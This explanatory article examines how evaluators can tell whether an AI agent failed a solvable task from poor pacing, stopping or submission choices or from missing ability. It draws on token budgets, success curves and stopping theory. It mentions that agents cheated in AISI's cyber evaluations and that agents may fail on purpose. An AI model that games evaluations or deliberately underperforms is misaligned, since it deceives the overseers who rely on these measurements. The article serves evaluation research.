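# Telling poor strategy from missing ability when an AI agent fails a solvable problem

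## How an agent's run ends and what "could have solved it" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and submit a result. Companies and government institutes measure agents by giving them problems with checkable answers and counting how many they solve. An agent can fail such a problem for two broad reasons. One is a capability gap, which means the agent could not have solved the problem with any reasonable use of the resources in question. The other is a strategic failure, which means the agent could have solved it but failed because of how it spent its effort, when it stopped or what it submitted. "Strategic" here does not imply deceit, and an agent that fails on purpose is a separate case.

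Fixing a capability gap takes a better model, but a higher limit or a changed instruction may be enough to fix a strategic failure. A government that mistakes strategic failures for capability gaps will underestimate what a system can do. The usual score does not show which occurred, because it records only whether the agent succeeded.

### The loop and its endings

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. The model reads the prompt as tokens (numbered pieces of text) and generates either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the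 model writes a message with no tool request. Because the prompt grows with every pass and a model can take in only so much text at once, the software eventually replaces the older history with a summary.

Evaluators call this surrounding software the harness. It supplies the tools, the memory, the limits and the means of submitting an answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the agent's last action.

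When a run ends depends on the harness. One example is Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes the framework's standard agent, which loops until the model calls a submit tool. If the model stops using tools before then, the harness prompts it to continue or submit. By default, the model gets one attempt. According to AISI's *inspect ai.agent*, an evaluator can also leave out the submit tool, in which case the run ends the first time the model responds without calling a tool. Writing a paragraph of commentary without a tool call would therefore end the run and lead to scoring in this set-up, but not in the standard one.

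Evaluators also impose a budget, a limit on the run in tokens, steps, time or money. The example in AISI's *Setting Limits* allows ten minutes of working time, with a backup limit of thirty minutes of clock time. A run can therefore end in four ways: the agent submits, gives up, exhausts its budget or crashes.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) counted the ways failed runs ended. They gave nine models reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a compiled program without its source code. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ran out of budget, 25% ended with the agent giving up, 19% hit a cap on planning rounds, 4% ended in tool errors, and the harness killed or timed out the remaining 2%. The mix varied widely by model. OpenAI's Codex model gave up in 98% of its failures, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95%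 of its failures.

An agent that is hopelessly stuck can keep spending tokens until the limit stops it, so the way these runs ended doesn't show that Sonnet needed more budget or Codex more persistence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, reports that one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate, so most of those runs would have failed with the higher limit too.

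### The success curve

To see what a budget does, evaluators plot an agent's probability of solving a task against the budget it gets. This is the success curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define it as follows for tasks that an agent either solves or does not. For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and let *κᵢ* be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. Over *N* runs, success at budget *t* is

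S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where the last term equals 1 if the solution arrived within the budget and 0 if it did not. Suppose an agent makes five runs and solves the task in three of them, after half a million, 2 million and 8 million tokens. The curve stands at 20% for a budget of 1 million, 40% for 2 million and 60% for 8 million. An evaluator who capped every run at 1 million would report 20%.

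The plateau is the part of the curve where more budget no longer raises success. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if its slope between half the maximum budget and the maximum is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They warn that a cap on turns or a timeout can flatten a curve artificially. Real plateaus can also have different causes. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, the oldest and the newest of five models both levelled off, the oldest apparently because it could get no further and the newest because it was already completing most of the steps.

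Such a curve can be drawn without new runs at every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies lower budgets to finished runs, counting a success only if it came within the lower budget. This keeps the model and its actions identical across budgets. But it assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a tighter limit, which is doubtful if the agent can see its limit.

### Three decisions that can go wrong

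An agent has to decide where its effort goes, when to stop and what to submit.

An agent can have a large enough budget and still use too much of it on the wrong things. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), where agents built simulation models of circuits, some runs used up the budget before the agent had written anything. Doubling the output-token budget to 230,000 significantly raised the number of solved tasks, to 32 of 62 in one hardware configuration. That result is equally consistent with poor allocation and with tasks that need that many tokens.

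An agent can stop too late as well as too early. In 4 of 24 runs in the same experiment, the agent kept working until the cap cut it off, although a model that passed the test was already on disk. The experimenters then added a line to every tool result giving the tokens used and the tokens left. None of the 16 runs with this line ended that way, and runs that hit the cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. The pass rate did not change significantly (14 of 24 before, 12 of 16 after), but the energy used per solved task fell by about 40%. Stopping late in this case mostly wasted electricity. Stopping too early is worse because it can lose the solution altogether.

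The remaining decision is which answer to hand in. If a run produced a correct answer but the agent handed in a different one, that is a submission failure. The success curve of McFadyen and colleagues doesn't show these failures, because it credits each run with its best submission. When they scored only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback on correctness, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, models that found a correct answer stayed with it, and scores did not fall.

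### What "solvable" can mean

Calling any of these a strategic failure means claiming that the agent could have solved the problem, and people support that claim with quite different facts.

Saying that an agent "could have solved" a problem sometimes means that a valid solution exists. Task writers can establish this with a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader, and Anthropic recommends writing one for every task. The phrase can also mean that a person or another agent has solved the problem, but human ability can be measured in different ways. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on abstract visual puzzles, separates the average score, which reflects what a paid online worker typically does at a given pay rate, from whether any human could solve the puzzle in principle. Sometimes the phrase means that the same agent has solved the problem under other conditions,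 such as a larger budget, a different instruction or another run.

Only success by the same agent bears directly on that agent's ability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM will fail a problem that has a reference solution and that a thousand people have solved, and neither fact gives any reason to think it was close. Those facts are the same for every agent that takes the test, so they cannot separate an able agent from an incapable one. Even success by the same agent can mislead, because UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any answer. Its pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, therefore rises slowly with *k* even though it has no ability.

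### Competence, performance and "trying"

Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and one who knows it and fails from anxiety. According to the paper, researchers on language models mostly worry about the first case, so they discount successes but take failures at face value. But an agent that fails may do better with more resources. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added nearly 12 percentage points on average, with wide differences between models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability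 measurements in large language models* (2023) reports the linguist Katzir's view that people can recover from grammatical slips with more time, while for language models further time and resources are "of no use". Whether or not this is true of grammar, it does not carry over to agents.

Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do something if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under some set of background conditions, such as the prompt, the surrounding software and the time allowed. A model "tries" if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which requires no will or intention. To test for this, they propose that the output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "what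 is" becomes "what is the sum of". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the test, even though 57 is the correct sum. The evaluator discards outputs that were not tries and looks at how reliably the rest succeed.

The test suits a single answer to a single question, and Harding and Sharadin leave open what should replace it for larger systems built around language models. Suppose an agent stops early with the message "I could not find the password". The message would be the same if the password were different, so under a literal reading of the test the agent was not trying, and the evaluator should discard the run. Discarding such runs makes it far too easy to credit an agent with ability. An agent that solves 10 problems, gets 5 wrong and gives up on 85 would score 10 out of 15. Harding and Sharadin say that the evidence weakens as more outputs are discarded.

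If the evaluator applies the test to the whole run, they reach the opposite verdict. The agent's commands and scripts depended closely on the program it was working on, so it was trying, and its failure counts against it.

It is probably better to treat the stopping point as a background condition. The definition requires only that the agent succeed reliably under some set of conditions, so the evaluator should change the harness or the budget and see what the agent does. However, Harding and Sharadin also suggest that software which stays fixed across all evaluations is best treated as part of the model, and they distinguish a general ability from an ability in one particular deployment. A model may be able to solve a problem in general but not inside a product that lets it quit after ten minutes.

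### One zero, five causes

In an invented run, an agent receives a compiled program and has 2 million tokens to find the password it accepts. The program scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with a stored value. The agent scores zero, and any of the following could have happened.

| Cause | What happened | How the run ended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The agent found the scrambling routine but could not reverse it, and ten times the budget would not have helped | Budget exhausted | 0 |
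| Bad allocation | A short script would have reversed the routine, and the agent could have written it, but it spent its tokens guessing passwords | Budget exhausted | 0 |
| Early stopping | The agent had reversed half the routine after 300,000 tokens and reported that it could not go on | Gave up | 0 |
| Wrong submission | The agent's script printed the right password among several candidates, and the agent handed in another | Submitted | 0 |
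| Faulty test | The agent handed in the right password, and the checker rejected it because of a stray space in the stored answer | Submitted | 0 |

Knowing how a run ended only slightly narrows down why the agent failed. The agent that could not reverse the routine might instead have given up after 300,000 tokens, and its record would then look much like the one for early stopping. Partial progress does not settle the cause either. In experiments by Benkraouda and colleagues, Codex completed the largest share of the reverse-engineering stages of any model under the standard prompt but captured the fewest flags. It may have made poor use of good work, or it may have lacked an ability needed for the last step. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a single failure of this kind as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

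Researchers and evaluators tend to hold one of three views about whether these failures usually come from poor strategy or missing ability. The first is that a score taken while success is still rising with the budget is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* states this view most plainly. The second is that spending effort well is part of ability, so an agent that works on the wrong thing, stops at the wrong time or submits the wrong answer is less able, even if it might have done better in a more forgiving set-up. The third is that most agents stop because they have no workable idea left, so extra budget or persistence will fix few of their failures, as Benkraouda and colleagues found in reverse engineering.

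## The view that failure under a budget is only a lower bound on ability

AISI treats an agent's capability as a curve over compute, and considers a score taken while the curve is still rising to be a lower bound. Part of this is true by arithmetic, because a success curve cannot fall as the budget grows. But the size of the gap between that score and the agent's full capability needs evidence. AISI argues that evaluators' usual budgets hide a large share of what recent agents can do, and that this share grows as models improve.

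### AISI's evidence

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, compared models released before and during November 2025 on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (passes through the agent's loop). Until November 2025, extra budget had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. The newer models kept solving more tasks as the budget grew. Each doubling of AISI's token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

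That 8% would be only about six tasks, since McFadyen and colleagues, who reuse AISI's cyber results, count 71 tasks in the suite. AISI says its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely. With so few runs per task, some of the late successes might have come earlier in another set of runs.

AISI later extended the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects, the gain was about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. AISI does not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

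The effect on time horizons was larger. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates it by assigning each hacking task a human completion time, counting the model's successes within a given budget, and fitting a curve of success against human time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. Lyptus Research found a similar effect, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

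The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because it probably lies beyond anything AISI tested. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer.

The budget also affects how fast the field appears to progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI still used a cap of 2.5 million tokens for the trend it published in May, while stating that the cap understates what models can do. A constant cap makes old and new models comparable, and without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap clearly caused some failures in the May results. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but it solved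 the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap.

All of this assumes the late successes are genuine. AISI (2026) has since reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a longer run gives an agent more time to find a shortcut.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the tokens agents needed with the time people needed on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any agent. The relationship is a power law. If *h* is human time and *T* is the number of tokens, then

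T = c · h^b

where *c* is a constant and *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The longest task that an agent can finish within a budget *B* is therefore

h_max = (B / c)^(1/b)

Suppose *b* is 1 and a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is fifteen times what the agent needs for a ten-minute task, but it ends every run on a four-hour task before the agent can finish. Failures caused by the cap are therefore concentrated among the longest tasks. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

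Because AISI used the successes that took the fewest tokens, it infers that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and that the counts are not just a result of wasteful agents. The inference has some gaps, since the data leave out tasks that no agent solved, and experts had timed only a little over a third of AISI's hacking tasks by May. The other human times were estimates. AISI accepts that the minimum can also change. Its rule of thumb is that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, but in AISI's May results Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

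The token cap was probably not the only thing limiting agents, either. Under the power law, a 20-fold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens should lengthen the longest reachable task 20-fold if *b* is 1, and about 70-fold if *b* is 0.7. The measured horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because a time horizon requires 80% reliability, while the power law is based on single successes that used the fewest tokens. But it suggests that many long tasks stayed out of reach for reasons other than the cap.

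### Relaxing several limits at once

AISI's own staff ran the most detailed test of its view. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. They allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, which is ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. When the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary (compaction). The agent could submit up to 999 times, and after each submission the harness prompted it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The run ended if a separate model judged that the agent had submitted the same answer three or more times in a row.

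In one condition the agent learned whether its answer was right, and in the other only that it had been saved. Repeated submission raised success on every benchmark, by between 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when agents learned whether they were right and 9 when they did not, so some of the ability that appeared there with more attempts depended on the grader's feedback. An agent working on a real problem gets such feedback only if it has a reliable test to run.

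The gains from exceeding the usual token budgets varied widely. The last column of the table below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, to make extensions of different sizes comparable. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
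|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain came from a budget increase of less than 40%. Per tenfold increase in budget, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, although both rates are uncertain because TerminalBench's comes from a short stretch of the curve and FrontierMath's from only twelve problems. The table also helps to explain how AISI could report a 25% gain on the two software benchmarks. Most of that gain must come between 1 million tokens and the largest budgets in normal use, so an evaluator at the low end of normal practice would miss it.

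*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers a wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with four agent systems on four benchmarks. Solutions kept improving over the whole range, but additional tokens eventually improved them less.

### Which number to take from a curve

Evaluators usually have to reduce a curve to one number, and METR set out the options in a 2026 note. The invented agent from the previous section can illustrate them. It solved a task in one of five runs within half a million tokens, two within 2 million and three within 8 million.

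Most evaluators report the score at a fixed token budget, which for this agent is 20% at 1 million tokens. METR considers this good enough if the score levels off at a fairly low budget, but AISI objects to it when the score is still rising. An evaluator can instead raise the budget until more tokens make little difference and report the score at that plateau, which here is 60% if the score doesn't change after 8 million tokens. If the score never levels off, there is no plateau score to report.

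The evaluator can also fix the score and report how many tokens the agent needs to reach it. The agent needs 2 million tokens to reach 40%, and no known budget gets it to 80%. This measure is useful for tracking how fast the token requirement for a given ability falls, but less useful for tracking new abilities, because an older model may be unable to reach the score with any number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They improved less consistently in using fewer tokens.

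### Cutting one long run or stating many budgets

McFadyen and colleagues draw the curve by cutting long runs at many points. The other way is to make separate runs with budgets of 1 million, 2 million, 5 million and so on, and tell the agent its budget each time.

According to METR, the two methods are comparable only if the agent's actions depend on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to happen. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and an agent may too. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent's prompt includes a token budget and an instruction to decide before each step how many tokens to use. After each step, the agent learns how many it has left. An agent with these instructions and 1 million tokens might skip checks or try the quickest method first, and its run would then differ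 from the first million tokens of a run with a budget of 10 million.

If agents pace themselves, a curve made by cutting long runs off at smaller budgets will understate what they can do when told they have a small budget. The curve will look too steep, and the gap that AISI warns about will look too wide. METR says it is unclear how large the effect is in practice. The upper end of the curve is more reliable, because an agent that solved a task after 40 million tokens did solve it, whatever it would have done with a smaller budget.

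### When the curve goes flat

Extra compute does not help on every task. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examines.

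A plateau is also hard to establish. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 tasks and five runs of each per condition, 0.3 points is between one and two runs. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single success in the second half of the budget makes the curve count as rising.

Even a well-measured plateau describes performance with only one harness. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, simple harness and warn that other tools or other ways of dividing up the compute might produce larger gains. Their results support this warning, because between 92% and 100% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended when the agent kept repeating itself, not when it ran out of tokens. A higher token limit alone could not have helped those runs.

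Agents on longer projects leave budget unused too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which the agents could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any point. Both projects used less than half of their token budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A curve can therefore flatten because agents stop early or because they have reached the limit of their ability. To tell which, the evaluator has to run a rescue test, which means changing the stopping rule or the instruction and rerunning the failures.

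### What a success costs

A success may mean little to a user if it costs more than it is worth. METR's note accounts for this with the expenditure-adjusted score, which is the score that a user would value, if it were free, as much as the agent's best combination of score and cost. Suppose a user counts every million tokens as a loss of 5 percentage points. For the invented agent, the score after costs is 17.5% at half a million tokens, 30% at 2 million and 20% at 8 million. This user would stop at 2 million, although the agent would score higher before costs at 8 million. When a curve does not level off, no single budget is representative, so METR also suggests reporting how steeply the score rises with spending.

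AISI and Irregular measured cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high at very small budgets, where almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs where the agent has already made a fatal error or hit a problem it cannot solve.

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is little compared with hours of an expert's time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending can rise because agents do larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or because they use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. AISI's power law describes the first case. With an exponent of 1 or less, the tokens used per hour of human work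 stay level or fall as tasks get longer, so a large budget for a long task is not in itself extravagant.

Price matters more to the evaluator, who has to pay for many tasks and several runs of each. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's tool stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or has settled. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, though each remaining run still needs its full budget.

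### Budgets that mattered but went to waste

A pass rate that rises with the budget is evidence that the budget mattered, but not that the agent used it well. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, allowed 20 steps per round and then 40. The pass rate of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 3% to 13%, so its score at 20 steps was a lower bound on its ability. But the agent spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands, and it still hit the cap in 44% of rounds. The longest human reference solution took 18 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 hardly ever needed more than 20, and gained less than two percentage points from the higher cap. Twenty steps were enough for an agent that worked directly, so Gemini's failures at that cap came at least partly from wasted steps.

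An agent given more budget can also keep following a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents whose job is to improve other AI models. On easier tests, extra tokens produced clear gains, most of them early. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which is within the noise. The agents had used the tokens to refine their initial approach rather than look for a better one. The score would have looked like a plateau, although the agents might have done better with a different approach.

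In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable programs. A cap of 5 million tokens ended 21 of 60 runs. When the experimenters repeated those 21 without the cap, some agents improved substantially, but for most the shortfall had other causes.

### The minimum informative budget

To address the problem of plateaus, AISI proposes "minimum informative budgets", which involve checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. If it doesn't, a low score is better evidence of low ability, because a shortage of budget is no longer a likely explanation. By late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no post that turned the idea into a worked-out rule.

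Any such rule has to define when a task is within reach. McFadyen and colleagues require at least two successful runs, which guards against lucky results but can miss tasks the agent rarely solves. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, five runs will include two or more successes only about 8% of the time. The set of tasks within reach could therefore appear to stop growing while the agent is starting to solve new ones occasionally, and if the ability is dangerous, even occasional success may matter. The budget also has to be set separately for each model and harness, since newer models keep improving at budgets where older ones have levelled off.

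A minimum informative budget would apply to a whole set of tasks, but the agent may fail each task for a different reason. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) similarly argues that time-horizon curves drawn across tasks cannot separate what happens within a task from differences between tasks, while repeated runs of the same task can. Above the minimum budget, the cap is less likely to be the cause of a failure, but the agent can still fail because it used 50 million tokens on the wrong approach.

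## The view that spending effort well is part of ability

On the second view, an agent that spends 50 million tokens on the wrong approach is less able than one that would have changed course. Calling its failure strategic assumes that skill at solving problems is separate from skill at managing the work. But a user gets both at once, and choosing what to try next usually takes knowledge of the problem. An agent that guesses passwords when it could have written a script may not understand the program well enough to see that guessing is hopeless.

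### Doing the right thing in time

Computer science has a precise version of this view. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian criticised a standard that much AI research then aimed for, which required only that a program eventually return the right choice. They grant that such a program has an "in-principle" capacity to do the right thing, but a chess program can meet the standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

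They propose bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in the environments it faces, once delays count. In symbols, the best program for machine *M* is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

where *V* is the expected value of what the program does in the set of environments *E*.

In one of their examples, an agent can run procedures that take 2, 5 or 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent should run the 7-second procedure if the deadline is at 8 seconds, but the 5-second one if the deadline is at 6 seconds, because the 7-second procedure would finish too late and earn nothing. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time 30% of the time and earns 0.21 on average, while the 5-second one earns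 0.25. An agent that always runs the procedure with the best answers therefore does worse, on average, than one that runs the 5-second procedure.

Much the same is true of an AI agent that could have solved a problem with better pacing. A version that paced itself well would be a different program from the one tested.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to human thought. A person with limited time and attention should use the mental shortcut that maximises

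E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources]

where the cost reflects what else the person could have done with those resources. Lieder and Griffiths do not think people work this out before each decision. They believe that evolution and learning have mostly found good shortcuts in advance, which would make pacing a skill that people bring to a task. They also present the formula as a method for modelling the mind and not as a standard for grading it, so grading agents by it goes further than they do.

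### When to take another step

Both accounts imply that an agent should continue while the expected gain from another step exceeds its cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) expresses this as the value of computation, VOC. For a possible step *c* and the agent's current beliefs *b*,

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement from taking c and then continuing optimally − cost of those steps

The agent should stop when no available step has a positive value.

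The gain from a step has to include what the step makes possible later. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) examines a simpler rule that assumes the agent will take at most one more step. This rule tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind about what to do often takes several steps. Suppose an agent needs two more steps to finish, each step deducts 1 point, and completing both gives a 50% chance of earning 10 points. The first step earns nothing by itself, so the simpler rule stops. But taking both steps earns 5 points on average and loses only 2, so the agent should continue. The paper proves that the simpler rule never continues when the optimal rule would stop.

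They also prove that the average number of further steps an optimal agent takes is at most the gain it would get from perfect information, divided by the penalty for each step. If an agent is 80% sure of an answer worth 1 point, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01 points, it should take no more than 20 further steps on average, though a single run can take more.

When a benchmark doesn't penalize steps below the cap, the rule gives an agent no reason to stop early. Using the whole budget is then not a mistake, as long as the agent submits something before the end. To show that an agent stopped badly, an evaluator needs either a penalty on steps or evidence that the agent had nothing more to gain or lost an answer by waiting.

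### Forecasting failure

An agent can apply the stopping rule only if it can estimate its prospects, and most models overestimate them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and they chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and made almost no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept fewer and made money. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor decisions came from poor estimates. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

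Those models are now old, but newer ones make the same mistake. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, before starting, their chance of solving command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can tell partway through a run that it will fail. They recorded five models working without a budget limit on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. Afterwards, they showed each model its own work up to each step and asked it to estimate how much more budget it needed or declare the task impossible. Because the questions came after the run, they could not affect what the agent did.

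The models usually underestimated how much more of their budget they needed. In failed runs, they rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget, and most warnings that it was impossible came in the last fifth. The warnings were still useful, because stopping each run at the first one would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

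This does not show that the agents failed to use information they had, because nobody asked them for a forecast during the original runs. Stopping would have saved tokens but would not have solved any more tasks, and saved tokens raise a score only if the agent can use them on something else.

The quality of a model's forecasts was only weakly related to how many tasks it solved, with a correlation of about 0.35. This suggests that pacing is a distinct skill, which some models have more of than others, as the second view requires. But it also helps the other side, because if pacing is distinct, an evaluator can sensibly ask whether a failed agent lacked that skill or the ability to solve the task.

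Training results favour the second view a little more. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-7B, to make these forecasts on the box-pushing puzzles. Its accuracy at telling feasible from impossible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, and they infer that the ability had been latent. That inference is generous, because Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, solved only 7% of the puzzles, so a habit of answering "impossible" could account for part of the gain. Estimating the remaining tokens was harder to teach, and after further training the model's ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time. Models trained on one kind of task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their training reward, as one would expect if judging how much work remains requires knowledge of the task.

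*AllocBench* (2026) similarly reports that frontier models could allocate a budget in an abstract problem but failed when they had to decide whether to build a reusable tool. Training on the abstract problem sometimes did not carry over to the tool decision. *PORA* (2026) trains pacing directly. It compares the outcomes of short and long reasoning from the same point in a task to teach an agent when longer reasoning is worth its share of the budget.

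Coding agents make the opposite error when they predict minutes instead of tokens. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex predicted that they would take several times longer than they did, even on tasks they completed. The results can both be true, because an agent that does not know how fast it generates text may underestimate how many tokens it needs and still overestimate the time. The coding tests also had no time caps, while Lin and colleagues looked at many runs that failed under a limit. With a tool that showed the elapsed time, the coding agents could report almost perfectly how long they had worked.

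### Seeing that a search has failed and searching on

A good forecast helps only if the agent acts on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured forecasting and acting separately by giving agents a search tool that the experimenters could break. The agents had eight actions to answer a question that needed facts from two documents. In some conditions, every search returned a paragraph about something else. In others, the tool recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that gave up on it immediately would lose out. At each step, the experimenters also asked a copy of the agent whether the latest result was useful, then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the run.

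Every model whose judgements were recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right, presumably from memory. Those 114 questions closely fit the definition of a strategic failure, because the agent could answer them but kept searching.

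To find out what the agents' stopping did depend on, Zhang and colleagues compared runs in which every result had been useless with runs at the same step in which an earlier result had been useful. An agent that acts on growing evidence that a tool is broken should stop more often in the all-useless runs. Without intervention, the four open models stopped less often in them.

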